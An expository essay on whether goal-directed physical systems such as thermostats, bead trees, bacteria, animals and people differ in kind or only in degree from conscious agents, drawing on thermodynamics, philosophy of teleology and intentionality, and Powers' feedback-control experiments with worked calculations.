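# Whether goal-directed physical systems differ in kind from conscious agents

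## The question, the systems compared and the physics needed

Loosely speaking, a system is goal-directed when people find it natural to explain what it does by the state it ends up in. A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C. A string of metal beads in oil under a high voltage drifts to a spot where it draws more current. Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) call this drift "energy-seeking" in *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*. A person walks to a shop for bread. We can say that the thermostat tries to keep the room warm, the beads seek current and the person is trying to get bread. People disagree about whether these verbs describe the same kind of fact in each case, and about whether the person has a property the other two lack or just more of one they all share.

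Explanation by ends, or teleology, goes back to Aristotle, who found purposes throughout nature and did not think they required deliberation. From the seventeenth century on, physical science explained events by prior causes, so a goal, which lies in the future, seemed unable to cause anything. Engineers removed much of that difficulty in the 1940s with the theory of feedback. In a thermostat, for example, the present gap between the reading and the setting causes the correction. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, holds that goal-directedness presupposes neither backward causation nor conscious intention. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, reports that biologists now rarely make agency depend on conscious intention either. But what happens inside a thermostat and a person may still be quite different, since this is a fact about how researchers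 use the word "agency".

### Three properties under one word

The word "goal" is used for three different properties. The first is robustness, which means that the system reaches the same end from many starting points and despite interference, as a thermostat does when the weather changes. An observer can establish this by watching the system and interfering with it, without examining its internal workings. The second is representing an outcome and wanting it. A person walking to a bakery has something in her that represents bread, she values bread, and she takes a particular street because she believes it leads to some. If she learns that the shop is shut, she turns round. The third is experiencing the want, as a hungry person ordinarily feels her hunger. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system.

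A difference in kind could lie at any of these points, and where someone places it decides which experiments matter. Wanting something and feeling that want need not occur together. *Measuring anhedonia*, a review of methods for studying impaired responses to reward, describes a task in which people squeezed a grip to earn money. They put in more effort for larger sums even when they could not report how much was at stake. This does not demonstrate unfelt desire, since a person who cannot name the sum may still feel keen, but it is enough to show that the inference from "it wants" to "it feels" needs its own evidence. The converse inference is no safer, since someone absorbed in the colour of an evening sky has an experience and may want nothing.

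### Degree and kind

The philosopher Mortimer Adler defined differences of degree and of kind in a 1967 book on how humans differ from other animals, and he restates the definitions in *Intellect* (Adler, 2020). Two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, like a long runway and a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as vertebrates have backbones and invertebrates don't. One such property is enough for a difference in kind, however many other traits the two things share.

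Adler then divides differences in kind into superficial ones, which an underlying difference in degree explains, and radical ones, which have no such explanation. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind because people can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, but all three consist of the same molecules, which differ only in how they move. Adler therefore counts this difference as superficial. He hesitates to offer any example of a radical difference in inorganic nature or in life below the human level, because he expects that somebody would find an underlying continuum.

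Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, put the 1967 definitions into symbols and found them too easy to satisfy. In her version, x differs in kind from y whenever x has some property that y lacks and that does not come in degrees. By this definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. The definition of radical difference is even easier to satisfy. Every physical thing occupies a place and time that nothing else occupies, so everything would differ radically from everything else. She suggests restricting the properties that count.

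For goals, the natural restriction is to properties that change how behaviour must be explained. Two groups differ in kind when one has such a property and the other lacks it altogether. Ice and water differ in kind by this test, because the mechanics of rigid bodies does not describe a stream. A one-armed man does not differ in kind from other people, since his actions call for the same sort of explanation as theirs. A difference in kind can therefore rest on an underlying continuum, and showing that a rat differs in kind from a thermostat does not require showing that the rat's desires are independent of its neurons. Adler's radical difference is a much stronger claim.

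Levin and Resnik (2026) argue in *Mind Everywhere* that the difference is one of degree, since the pursuit of goals "comes in degrees". At the bottom of the scale it takes only persistence and plasticity, which a thermostat has and a lump of granite lacks. Conscious, deliberate action is at the top. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, an earlier statement of the approach, treats the simple self-correcting circuit as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. It argues that any complex mental capacity can be traced back through evolution to primitive forerunners. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't rule out a difference in kind, because gradual change can produce one, as when steady cooling turns steam into water and then ice.

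In *The Teleological Transitions in Evolution*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2019) instead distinguish three modes of being, each with its own type of goal. Living things maintain and reproduce themselves, sentient ones satisfy felt needs, and humans also pursue abstract ideas such as justice. Each mode has a marker that shows a lineage has reached it: unlimited heredity for the first, unlimited associative learning (roughly, open-ended learning within a lifetime) for the second, and unlimited use of symbols for the third. A thermostat does not reach even the first mode. But heredity and learning also come in limited forms, so these markers look much like Adler's superficial thresholds. The two camps may disagree more about how much a threshold matters than about what nature is like.

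Evidence for a difference of degree would be a series of intermediate systems that one form of explanation covers, with changes only in quantities such as the number of sensors or the length of memory. Evidence for a difference in kind would be a result that systems on one side never produce, however much we increase their existing capacities, and that nobody can explain without a new sort of variable, such as what the system takes to be true. A wide gap is not enough to show a difference in kind, because intermediates may be possible but happen to be missing. Economos notes that Adler himself allowed for such merely apparent differences in kind.

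### Seven systems

The seven cases cover most of the range of systems that people describe as having goals. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls until it comes to rest at the bottom. It is the control case because hardly anyone thinks it wants to be there. A thermostat compares a temperature reading with a setting that somebody else chose, and switches the heating on or off accordingly. The bead tree is the string of beads in oil, which often branches. Nobody chose its destination, and it falls apart when the voltage is turned off.

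A bacterium swims along a chemical gradient towards nutrients. Its movements depend on its internal state as well as the stimulus, and unlike the bead tree it makes copies of itself. A pigeon pecks at a lit disc when grain regularly follows the light, and a chick runs towards a dish of food. Both behaviours look like pursuit, and an experimenter can arrange for the pecking or running to make the bird lose the food. A rat presses a lever for food, and the experimenter can change how much the rat values that food before giving it access to the lever again. The person on the way to the shop can say what she is doing and why, and she is the only one of these systems that nearly everybody agrees both wants something and has experiences.

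### Entropy, free energy and driven systems

Thermodynamics is the theory of heat, work and the direction in which changes run. Entropy, its central quantity, measures roughly how widely energy and matter have spread over the arrangements open to them. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. For example, if 1,000 joules of heat pass from a radiator at 330 kelvin (57 °C) to air at 293 kelvin (20 °C), the radiator loses 1,000/330, or 3.03, joules per kelvin of entropy and the air gains 1,000/293, or 3.41, so the total rises by 0.38. Heat does not flow unaided from the cooler air to the warmer radiator, because that would lower the total entropy.

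A system that trades energy with its surroundings can lower its own entropy, as water does when it freezes. Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon (2020), in *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution*, set out the bookkeeping as

dS = dᵢS + dₑS

where dᵢS is the entropy that processes inside the system produce and dₑS is the entropy that crosses its boundary. The internal term is never negative. The boundary term can have either sign, so an orderly body can last as long as it passes entropy out at least as fast as it makes it.

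Free energy is the part of a system's energy that is available to do work. At constant temperature T and volume it is F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy and S the entropy, and the system changes until F reaches its minimum. The system is then at equilibrium, with no net flows. (At constant temperature and pressure, the Gibbs energy takes the place of F.) The marble behaves similarly, because friction turns its potential energy into heat until it can fall no further. Kondepudi and his co-authors call thermodynamics "end-directed" in this sense, because it predicts the final state but not the path. This sense is weak enough that a cup of tea cooling on a table also has an end. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts a ball at rest in a pit, which needs no upkeep, with a goal state far from equilibrium, which takes a continuing supply of energy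 to reach and maintain. A heated room in winter is an example of the second kind of state.

A driven system is kept out of equilibrium by an external supply of energy or matter. Physicists describe how strongly such a system is driven using its rate of entropy production, which is the sum of each flow multiplied by the force behind it. For a current I under a voltage V at temperature T, the rate is VI/T. Under the second law, this rate cannot be negative, but the law does not determine its size. For example, a resistor under a constant voltage warms up, its resistance rises, the current drops, and entropy production drops with it. The bead tree's reported movement towards higher entropy production therefore does not follow from the second law.

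Some driven systems organise themselves, such as a shallow layer of liquid warmed from below. While the temperature difference is small, heat is conducted up through still liquid and friction damps any stray movement. Past a threshold, a warm parcel that happens to rise is surrounded by cooler, denser liquid and keeps rising. The disturbance grows, and the layer settles into rolls that carry warm liquid up one side and cool liquid down the other. Whether a given roll turns clockwise or anticlockwise depends on microscopic fluctuations as it forms, or on slight flaws in the plates enclosing the liquid. The rolls re-form after being stirred and disappear if the heating stops.

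A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that exists only while energy or matter flows through it. A convection cell is the textbook example. Entropy production tends to rise when such a structure appears. Kondepudi and colleagues also classify living organisms as dissipative structures, because flows of energy and matter sustain them.

Heylighen uses these terms to define a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, meaning a state away from equilibrium that a system moves towards from many other states. This definition excludes the marble. On its own, it also seems to include the convection cell, which most people would hesitate to say has a goal. That hesitation may be prejudice, but more likely the definition captures robustness and does not cover wanting or experience.

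### What a physical account might leave out

A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat and so produces roughly a third of a joule per kelvin of entropy every second. She produces more when she walks to the shop, using free energy from food. A conscious person obeys the second law whatever she wants, so pointing out that the bead tree obeys physics isn't enough to show that it lacks a mind. Ball retells a thought experiment in which someone drops a cannonball and a pigeon from the Tower of Pisa. Newton's laws of motion predict the cannonball's whole path, while the pigeon flies off without breaking any of those laws.

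Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, distinguish weak teleology, in which physics and chemistry could in principle explain a goal-directed system completely, from strong teleology, in which only the goal could explain it. They exclude strong teleology from biology. Even if they are right and a full physical account would cover every step of the walk to the shop, it remains open whether that account omits anything a speaker asserts by attributing the goal.

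A physical description of the marble omits nothing, because "it heads for the bottom" adds nothing to the slope and the friction. Someone who says that a person is heading for bread also claims that something in her represents bread and that she values it. A physical account could well include both, as patterns of neural activity, and we would need to find out whether anything in a thermostat or a bead tree plays the same roles. Experience is harder to account for, because philosophers dispute whether even a complete physical description would capture what hunger feels like. Levin and Resnik expressly set that problem aside, so their scale from thermostat to person cannot settle it.

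Eight lines of inquiry bear on the question. Researchers can work out what a speaker is committed to by making a goal claim, which is any statement that a system aims at, seeks or tries to reach something. They can disturb the system to see whether it still pursues its goal, calculate how much of its behaviour thermodynamics explains, and compare predictions based on goals with predictions based on mechanism. They can also ask whether the goal belongs to the system or to an observer, and whether success matters to the system itself. With animals and people, they can alter beliefs and desires to see whether action follows, and try to isolate what conscious experience adds.

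## Reading what a goal claim says

"The thermostat is trying to keep the room at 20 °C" and "she is trying to get bread" have the same grammar but may mean quite different things. A descriptive goal claim is only a summary of where a system's behaviour tends to end up and how robustly it gets there. With an intentional goal claim, the speaker also means that the system represents an outcome, values it, and acts because it believes the action will bring that outcome about. People use "try", "seek" and even "want" for both, so the verb alone doesn't show which claim the speaker is making. Three checks on the wording help to tell them apart without an experiment.

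### Three checks

The first check is to paraphrase the claim, replacing the goal word with a statement about end states and causes, and see whether any meaning is lost. For the thermostat, the paraphrase might be that a switch closes and the boiler runs when the reading falls below 20 °C, and the switch opens when the reading rises above it, so the room stays near 20 °C in most weather. An engineer who said that the thermostat was "trying" would normally accept this as all she meant.

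"Her walks tend to end where there is bread" is a poor replacement for saying that a person wants bread. It is equally true of a commuter who passes the bakery every morning without thinking of bread. Adding what she would do in other circumstances does not help much, because whether she turns round when the shop shuts depends on whether she believes it has shut and what else she wants from that street. Any attempt to describe the desire as behaviour has to mention a belief, and describing the belief that way has to mention a desire. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued in 1957 that descriptions of behaviour can never replace reports of states of mind. W. V. Quine, who wanted to keep such reports out of science, agreed that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts.

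A fair paraphrase of a goal claim must include causes as well as end states. The biologist Ernst Mayr compared saying that the wood thrush migrates in the fall "in order to escape" bad weather with saying that it migrates "and thereby escapes" it. The second version leaves out why the bird migrates. In Mayr's view, the missing part is that an inherited programme controls the migration, without foresight by the thrush. So a failed paraphrase indicates an intentional claim only if something is still missing after the causes are included. The paraphrase must also describe those causes without mentioning what they represent. Replacing "she wants bread" with "a neural state that represents bread and gives it value is driving her legs" repeats the intentional claim in different words.

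The second check, substitution, is to describe the goal in another true way and see whether the claim stays true. Since 20 °C is 68 °F, a thermostat that aims at 20 °C also aims at 68 °F. But in the Greek legend, Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta and doesn't want to marry his mother, because he doesn't know that Jocasta is his mother. What a person wants depends on how they think of it, whereas a thermostat has no way of thinking of its target as 20 °C but not as 68 °F.

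Philosophers call verbs that behave like this "intensional", with an s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* gives the example of a thirsty man who wants water but does not want H₂O, because he believes H₂O is rat poison. The entry also notes that some philosophers think "he wants H₂O" is true and only sounds wrong. Even if they are right, what the man will reach for still depends on how he thinks of it.

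The substitution must also be between two names for the same thing, because swapping descriptions that merely happen to fit can fail for instruments too. Suppose the museum next door is also at 20 °C. We might hesitate to say that the thermostat aims at the museum's temperature, since it wouldn't respond to a change there. Similarly, a compass carries information about where the North Pole is but not about where polar bears live, even if they all live at the Pole, because no law of nature keeps them there. When a law does connect two things, an instrument can't indicate one without the other. If a law ties current to voltage, a meter that indicates the current also indicates a voltage difference. But a person who doesn't know the law can believe there is a current without having any belief about the voltage.

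The third check is whether the goal can be something that does not exist. People can search for a fountain of eternal youth or set out for a bakery that burned down in the night. The thermostat is a less clear case. If the boiler is broken, we would still say that the thermostat was trying to warm the room to 20 °C, even though the room may never get there. This only means that the dial is set to 20 and the switch stays closed at any lower reading. Both are facts about the thermostat's present state, and neither requires it to have an idea of a warm room.

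A salmon swimming home to spawn is a harder case, because the stream where it hatched may have dried up. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, argues that such cases undermine any definition of goal-directedness based on feedback alone, an objection Richard Taylor raised against cybernetics in 1950. A stream that no longer exists cannot send signals to correct the fish's course. Something in the salmon presumably stands in for the stream, but it doesn't follow that the salmon wants to get there.

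The third check is the weakest of the three, as the verb "need" shows. A team can need a better coach when none is available, so the object of a need can be missing. But a thirsty man needs H₂O whatever he believes about it, so replacing "water" with "H₂O" keeps a claim about what he needs true, while it can make a claim about what he wants false. "The plant needs water" therefore implies nothing about how the plant represents water. Substitution gives the best evidence that a claim is intentional, because it fails when the claim depends on how the system represents things.

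### Which reading is basic

If the intentional reading is basic, talk of a thermostat's goal is derived from talk of human desire and may be only a figure of speech. If the descriptive reading is basic, human desire is one special way of being directed at a goal. The disagreement goes back at least to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790).

Kant held that an organism is a "natural purpose", in which every part is both a means and an end for the others. A tree's roots, for example, supply its leaves with water, and the leaves supply the roots with sugar. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, explains that Kant compared organisms with artefacts because both have an intricate order that seems very unlikely to arise from matter alone. But a knife gets its purpose from whoever made or uses it, whereas an organism grows, repairs itself and reproduces by its own activity.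 Kant thought that human beings cannot help understanding organisms as if they were purposive, but that the purposes we see in nature are only apparent and result from the limits of our own minds. A Kantian who describes a tree as if somebody had designed it is therefore not claiming that anybody did, or that the tree wants anything.

Darwin's theory is the main difficulty for this position. Natural selection explains how intricate order arises without a designer, real or imagined, so biologists seem free to drop the "as if". A Kantian can reply that selection explains how the order came about, but not what it is about an organism that directs its activity towards its own growth and survival. This reply shows that a question remains, but not that the limits of our minds prevent us from answering it, and twentieth-century biologists thought they could answer it.

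The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomic" in 1958 to describe end-directed systems without suggesting that future events cause present ones. His colleagues had been willing to write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but they avoided writing that it came ashore to lay them, for fear of suggesting this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) describes the view as treating teleonomy as something for scientists to explain, not as an explanation itself. On this view, "The turtle came ashore to lay its eggs" is a descriptive goal claim, and we can understand it without knowing what the turtle had in mind.

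Mayr took over the word "teleonomic" in the 1960s and changed its meaning. In 1974 he defined a teleonomic process as one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program", by which he chiefly meant instructions in DNA. The program exists before the process starts, so nothing has to act backwards in time. Some programs are closed, meaning that the genes fix their instructions, and others are open, meaning that learning can modify them. Mayr's examples include cell division and a bacterium's movement towards more oxygen. He reserved "purposive" for behaviour in which an animal has a mental representation of a goal and acts to attain it, as he thought many mammals and birds do. His distinction is much like the one between descriptive and intentional claims, except that his descriptive category also specifies a cause.

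The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that we cannot observe the programme, so our judgements about which processes have goals must rest on something else. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses how we recognise a thing with what makes it that thing. We recognise gold by its colour, for instance, but the colour does not make it gold. Nagel's example of the knee reflex is a stronger objection, since the reflex is programmed if anything is, yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. An even more serious problem for Mayr is that the genome does not work much like a programme. Cells switch genes on and off in response to their surroundings, so the DNA does not simply start a process and then direct it.

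Okasha's suggested repair is to drop the programme and keep the idea of an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end point and helps bring it about. This would cover the salmon and its dried-up stream. It is less clear that it covers a tadpole turning into a frog, because something in the tadpole's genome would have to represent a frog. The repair also blurs the line between the two readings, since a system with such a state would meet one condition of an intentional goal claim, representing the outcome, but might meet neither of the others.

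Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) offers a single account of goal talk about people, animals and machines, starting with people. According to Okasha, Woodfield held that the core concept of a goal involves wanting to achieve something, and that we extend the concept to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like a want. On this view, the person is the standard case, and a thermostat has a goal, if at all, because its setting works a little like a desire and its reading a little like a belief.

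Nagel thought the tadpole was a counterexample to this as well. He considered its development into a frog clearly goal-directed, and he saw no useful sense in which genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees about the tadpole but thinks that something of Woodfield's view may survive. Perhaps a tadpole's growth, a firefly's mating display and the production of immune cells share no mechanism and are alike only in that they strike us as the work of someone pursuing a goal. Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none, which fits this suggestion. But the same tendency would also lead people to see purposes where they do exist, so we cannot use the finding to tell which of our goal claims are mistaken.

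The philosopher John Searle distinguished more sharply between three categories. A person's wish for bread has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about bread regardless of how anyone interprets it. The word "bread" on a shopping list has derived intentionality, because it is about bread only through the people who use the word. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Searle's view that the meaning of language rests on the more basic intentionality of the mind or brain. As-if intentionality is not really intentionality. We say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that a carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture, and nobody takes us literally. The thermostat illustrates two of the categories, since the "20" on its dial has derived intentionality while its "wanting" 20 °C is only as-if.

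Searle also held that intrinsic intentionality always presents its object under some aspect. Oedipus, for example, thinks of Jocasta as the queen and not as his mother. The substitution check detects this feature. Searle argued that any state with such an aspect must in principle be able to become conscious, which would tie wanting much more closely to experience than the other positions do.

Daniel Dennett has objected that natural selection produced our minds, so human intentionality is derived too, and there is no sharp line between intrinsic and derived intentionality. But natural selection doesn't interpret anything and has no meanings to pass on. The "20" on the dial would mean nothing if there had never been people to read it, whereas a hungry woman's wish for bread needs no outside interpreter, whatever process gave her a brain. I think this is a good defence of the distinction. It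 helps less with a bacterium, because nobody has given the organism a meaning and the question is whether it has any.

That line matters less to the question of kind than the dispute about basic meanings might suggest. Even if people first learned the word "goal" from their own desires, a descriptive goal claim about a thermostat can be literally true. Similarly, people may have learned the word "force" from pushing and pulling, but a magnet exerts a force without effort.

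### From goals to functions and back

In the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of biology discussed goals and functions together and gave them about equal attention. Later they wrote mostly about functions. Okasha offers several reasons for the change. Cybernetics, which had made goals look scientifically respectable, went out of fashion. None of the leading definitions of goal-directedness could at once exclude the marble in the bowl, pick out a single goal for each process and allow for goals that do not exist. Finally, biologists write about functions all the time but seldom about goals, so philosophers who wanted to analyse the language of science had more reason to study functions.

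Functions differ from goals. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is, since only activities and the organisms that engage in them have goals. When a behaviour has both, its goal can differ from its function. Some plankton move up and down in the water each day in response to light, and the philosopher Larry Wright took their goal to be a constant light level, which experiments with artificial lamps could establish. The movement's function is the benefit that led selection to favour it, which is probably something that goes along with light, such as avoiding predators.

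Functions suit a biologist who wants to avoid talk of minds, because they involve no desire. On a common account, the function of the heart is to pump blood because pumping blood led selection to preserve hearts. On this account, a diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function, and holding up spectacles is not a function of the nose. But functions belong to individual traits, while goals belong to whole organisms, and Okasha thinks this is one reason goals remain useful.

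Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were an agent. They may say, for instance, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. The paraphrase check shows that this is not an intentional goal claim, despite the word "want". A biologist would willingly replace it with a statement about which behaviour past selection favoured, and would not withdraw the original claim on learning that bees have no desires. According to Okasha, the talk of wanting still conveys something a list of functions does not, that the organism's traits all contribute to one overall end, its reproductive success.

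This assumption of unity can be false. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant X chromosome that stops them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. Their working sperm therefore carry the variant, which benefits the chromosome, but the males make far fewer sperm, which harms the fly. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and allow the parasite to complete its life cycle. A biologist who asked what the ant was trying to achieve would misunderstand the climb. Describing an organism as an agent can be wrong in this way, so when the description is right, it is a substantive claim about how the organism's traits evolved, though not about its mind.

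Some researchers have also returned to treating goals more literally. Researchers on animal behaviour argue that some animals act on representations of what they want, and Okasha thinks this is likely for at least some species. In metaphysics, Tugby argues in *Teleology* (2024) that functions ultimately depend on goals, which reverses the earlier order of priority. Nahas similarly argues that the purposes of artefacts depend on the agency of organisms, so we cannot explain a living thing's goals by comparing it to a machine.

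A post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *The intellectual vacuity of attributing "agency" and "purpose" to organisms* (2024), complains about the large sums the John Templeton Foundation has spent on the subject, including a grant of more than $14.6 million for work towards a "science of purpose". The money may help explain why so many people now write about purpose, but it doesn't affect whether they are right. A better reason for caution is that "agency" and "purpose" can shift from a descriptive to an intentional meaning within a single argument, and the three checks help catch this.

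### What the wording cannot settle

The checks can mislead even as guides to meaning. "Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline" can be true while "Tom knows that Tully denounced Catiline" is false, though Cicero and Tully were the same man. Yet a report of knowledge fails the missing-object check, because nobody can know something false, even though knowledge is a state of mind. Statements about laws of nature have the opposite problem, since they resist some substitutions but have nothing to do with minds. Where the checks disagree, it is best to ask the speaker what discovery would make her withdraw the claim.

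Once we know what a goal claim means, we still have to find out whether it is true. A physicist who calls the bead tree "energy-seeking" may mean only that it tends to move to where it draws more current. Someone else might mean that the beads want the current and move because they expect to find it. The checks would correctly classify this second claim as intentional, but it would very probably be false. They would also classify "Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta" as intentional, and that claim is true in the legend. To find out whether an intentional claim is true, we have to examine the system itself.

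## Disturbing the system to see whether it holds to its goal

The simplest way to test whether a system holds to a goal is to interfere with it and see whether it still reaches the same end. If a room stays warm after someone opens a window, or someone walking to a shop still gets there when roadworks close a street, the result did not depend on one particular course of events. In the 1940s this everyday reasoning became a theory of purpose meant to cover both people and machines.

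### The 1943 classification

The theory began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page essay by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay describes any object, living or not, by its inputs and outputs, deliberately ignores what is inside, and sorts behaviour by four successive divisions.

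Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes straight from outside, as when someone throws a stone. A bird's soaring flight also counts as passive, because the energy it exploits stays in the surrounding air. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. The movement of a torpedo that homes on its target has such a final condition, but the movement of a clock does not, even though the clock serves its owner's purposes.

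Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal alter the movement while it is in progress. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for this, so its strike is purposeful without feedback. The feedback must also be negative, meaning that the gap between the present state and a reference state drives action that shrinks the gap. Behaviour can also be predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba follows a source to where it is now, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

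The essay's best evidence that nerves and machines face the same problem is a patient with damage to the cerebellum. He seems normal at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings in wider and wider arcs as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A machine that steers towards a moving light can fail in the same way. If it overshoots badly, it receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further on the other side, and finally misses. Rosenblueth and his co-authors inferred that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The case supports that inference, but it also shows a limit of the whole approach. The patient presumably wants the water as much as anyone, so a system can have a goal and still fail to hold to it.

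Rosenblueth and colleagues concluded from this that the same methods suited machines and organisms. They wrote that whether this would always be so might depend on whether one group had some distinctive characteristic that the other lacked, and that "such qualitative differences have not appeared so far". Having such a characteristic is almost exactly how Adler defines a difference in kind. Rosenblueth and colleagues did see narrower differences. No machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolled on wheels. They also suggested that part of the gap between humans and other mammals might lie in how many orders of prediction each can manage, which would make that part a difference of degree.

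But their method was unlikely to reveal a difference in kind, because it set aside the internal organisation of the things they compared. They acknowledged that studying this organisation reveals "deep differences", though the ones they listed concerned materials, energy and speed. If wanting something depends on how a system represents an outcome, comparing inputs and outputs may miss it.

### A thermostat in numbers

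An ordinary thermostat switches the heating fully on or off, so the room wavers around the setting. The arithmetic is easier for a proportional one, which heats harder the colder the room gets. Suppose that a room loses 150 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than outside, and that the heater gives 1,500 watts for every degree by which the room is below 20 °C. The room settles at the temperature T where gain and loss are equal. If T₀ is the outside temperature, then

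1,500 (20 − T) = 150 (T − T₀), which gives T = (200 + T₀)/11.

When it is 5 °C outside, the room settles at 18.6 °C and the heater gives about 2,045 watts. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the room settles at 17.7 °C and the heater gives about 3,409 watts. A heater fixed at 2,045 watts would have let the room cool by the full 10 °C, to 8.6 °C. Feedback reduces the drop to 0.9 °C, one eleventh as much.

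The room never reaches 20 °C in either case, because the heater produces heat only when the room is colder than the setting. An observer who saw only the room temperature would guess that the goal was about 18 °C. To find the setting, she would have to plot the heater's output against the room temperature and see where the output falls to zero.

Making the heater ten times as responsive would bring the two temperatures to 19.85 °C and 19.75 °C. But if the sensor were slow, such a responsive heater would keep running after the room was warm enough and then stay off too long, like the patient's hand swinging past his mouth. The heater's power also matters. If it cannot give more than 4,000 watts, it reaches that limit when the outside temperature is about −9 °C, and below that the room cools by one degree for every degree the outside temperature falls. A thermostat therefore holds to its goal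 only against certain disturbances.

### Testing for the controlled variable

We know what a thermostat controls because somebody built it for that purpose. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes how to find out what a system controls when nobody knows. The experimenter guesses which variable the system is controlling, disturbs that variable, and calculates how much it should change if nothing opposes the disturbance. If it changes much less, she looks for the action that opposed the disturbance. Finally, she stops the system from sensing the variable and checks that the control disappears.

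In the room example, the experimenter guesses that the system controls temperature and tests this when the outdoor temperature falls by 10 °C. The room would be expected to cool by 10 °C too, but it cools by only 0.9 °C because the heater supplies an extra 1,364 watts. If the experimenter then seals the sensor in a box at a constant 18.6 °C, the heater stays at 2,045 watts and the room cools by the full 10 °C. This also shows that a thermostat strictly controls its own reading, not the room's temperature. Powers makes the general point that control systems control what they sense, and that engineers have to make sure this matches what the user cares about.

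A rise of one degree in the room cuts the heating by 1,500 watts, which on its own would cool the room by 1,500/150, or 10, degrees. The loop gain, which is the effect of a change after one trip round the loop, is therefore −10. In general, the change that remains after control is the change expected without control divided by one minus the loop gain. Here, an expected change of 10 °C shrinks to 10/11, or 0.9 °C. Powers estimated the loop gain of people in a simple tracking task at −30 or stronger, which means that they cancelled about 97% of each disturbance.

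The experiment that best illustrates the test used four bars of light that moved up and down on a screen, each under its own random disturbance. One handle moved all four at once, the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked each person to pick any bar and hold it steady. He then compared how much each bar varied with how much it was expected to vary, given the movements of the handle and the disturbance. His stability factor is zero when the two match and negative when the bar varies less than expected. It was typically between −4 and −9 for the chosen bar. For the others, it stayed between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to zero in ten-minute runs. When he covered the chosen bar with cardboard, the person lost control of it, but covering the others made no difference.

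The position of the handle normally correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the person could not see, and below 0.1 with the bar, which was the only information the person had. An experimenter who relied on correlations to find the stimulus behind the response would have wrongly ruled out the bar.

In *Living Control Systems*, Jones, Grice and Abramson (2025) applied the same approach to honey bees. They trained 14 bees to land on an orange target for sugar water, then set up a fan 20 centimetres away that blew at 3.6 metres per second. They moved the fan to a new side after every three trials. Thirteen bees landed on every trial, and the other never landed once the fan was on. The bees landed into the wind in 111 of the 114 successful landings with the fan on, wherever it stood, so they were not repeating a learned path. The researchers take the controlled variable to be the bee's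 distance from the target. They did not hide the target or calculate where the wind would have carried a bee that made no correction, so the experiment is stronger evidence of flexible pursuit than of which variable the bees control.

Powers uses "purpose" for the value that a living system defends. He stresses that in his experiments the person chose this value, since the apparatus allowed at least 16 different features of the display to be held steady. He also wrote a computer model of a person doing a harder version of the tracking task, and apart from the first move its results were indistinguishable from a real subject's. The person understood the instructions and may have wanted to please the experimenter or been bored, but the model had no such mental states. Passing the test therefore supports a quantitative, descriptive claim about a system's goal, but does not settle whether an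 intentional claim is also true.

### The marble passes too

Even the descriptive claim is in trouble if the marble passes. Suppose that weak springs hold a marble in the middle of a flat tray, and a steady draught pushes it 10 millimetres to one side. Now replace the tray with a bowl whose slope pushes the marble back ten times as hard, per millimetre, as the springs do. If the springs have stiffness k, the same draught now moves the marble a distance x, where

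10k = (k + 10k) x, so x = 10/11, or 0.9 millimetres.

This is the same calculation as for the room. The springs correspond to heat loss through the walls, and the bowl corresponds to the heater. Someone who saw only the two sets of figures could not tell which belonged to the thermostat.

Ernest Nagel described goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. It is plastic if the system can reach the goal by different paths or from different starting points, and persistent if the system adjusts when something threatens to stop it. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl meets both conditions, and Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. Nagel himself admitted that if marbles counted as having goals, "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau rejects the suggestion that a system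 has a goal when somebody takes an interest in its end state, because organisms that nobody has discovered have goals, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give it one.

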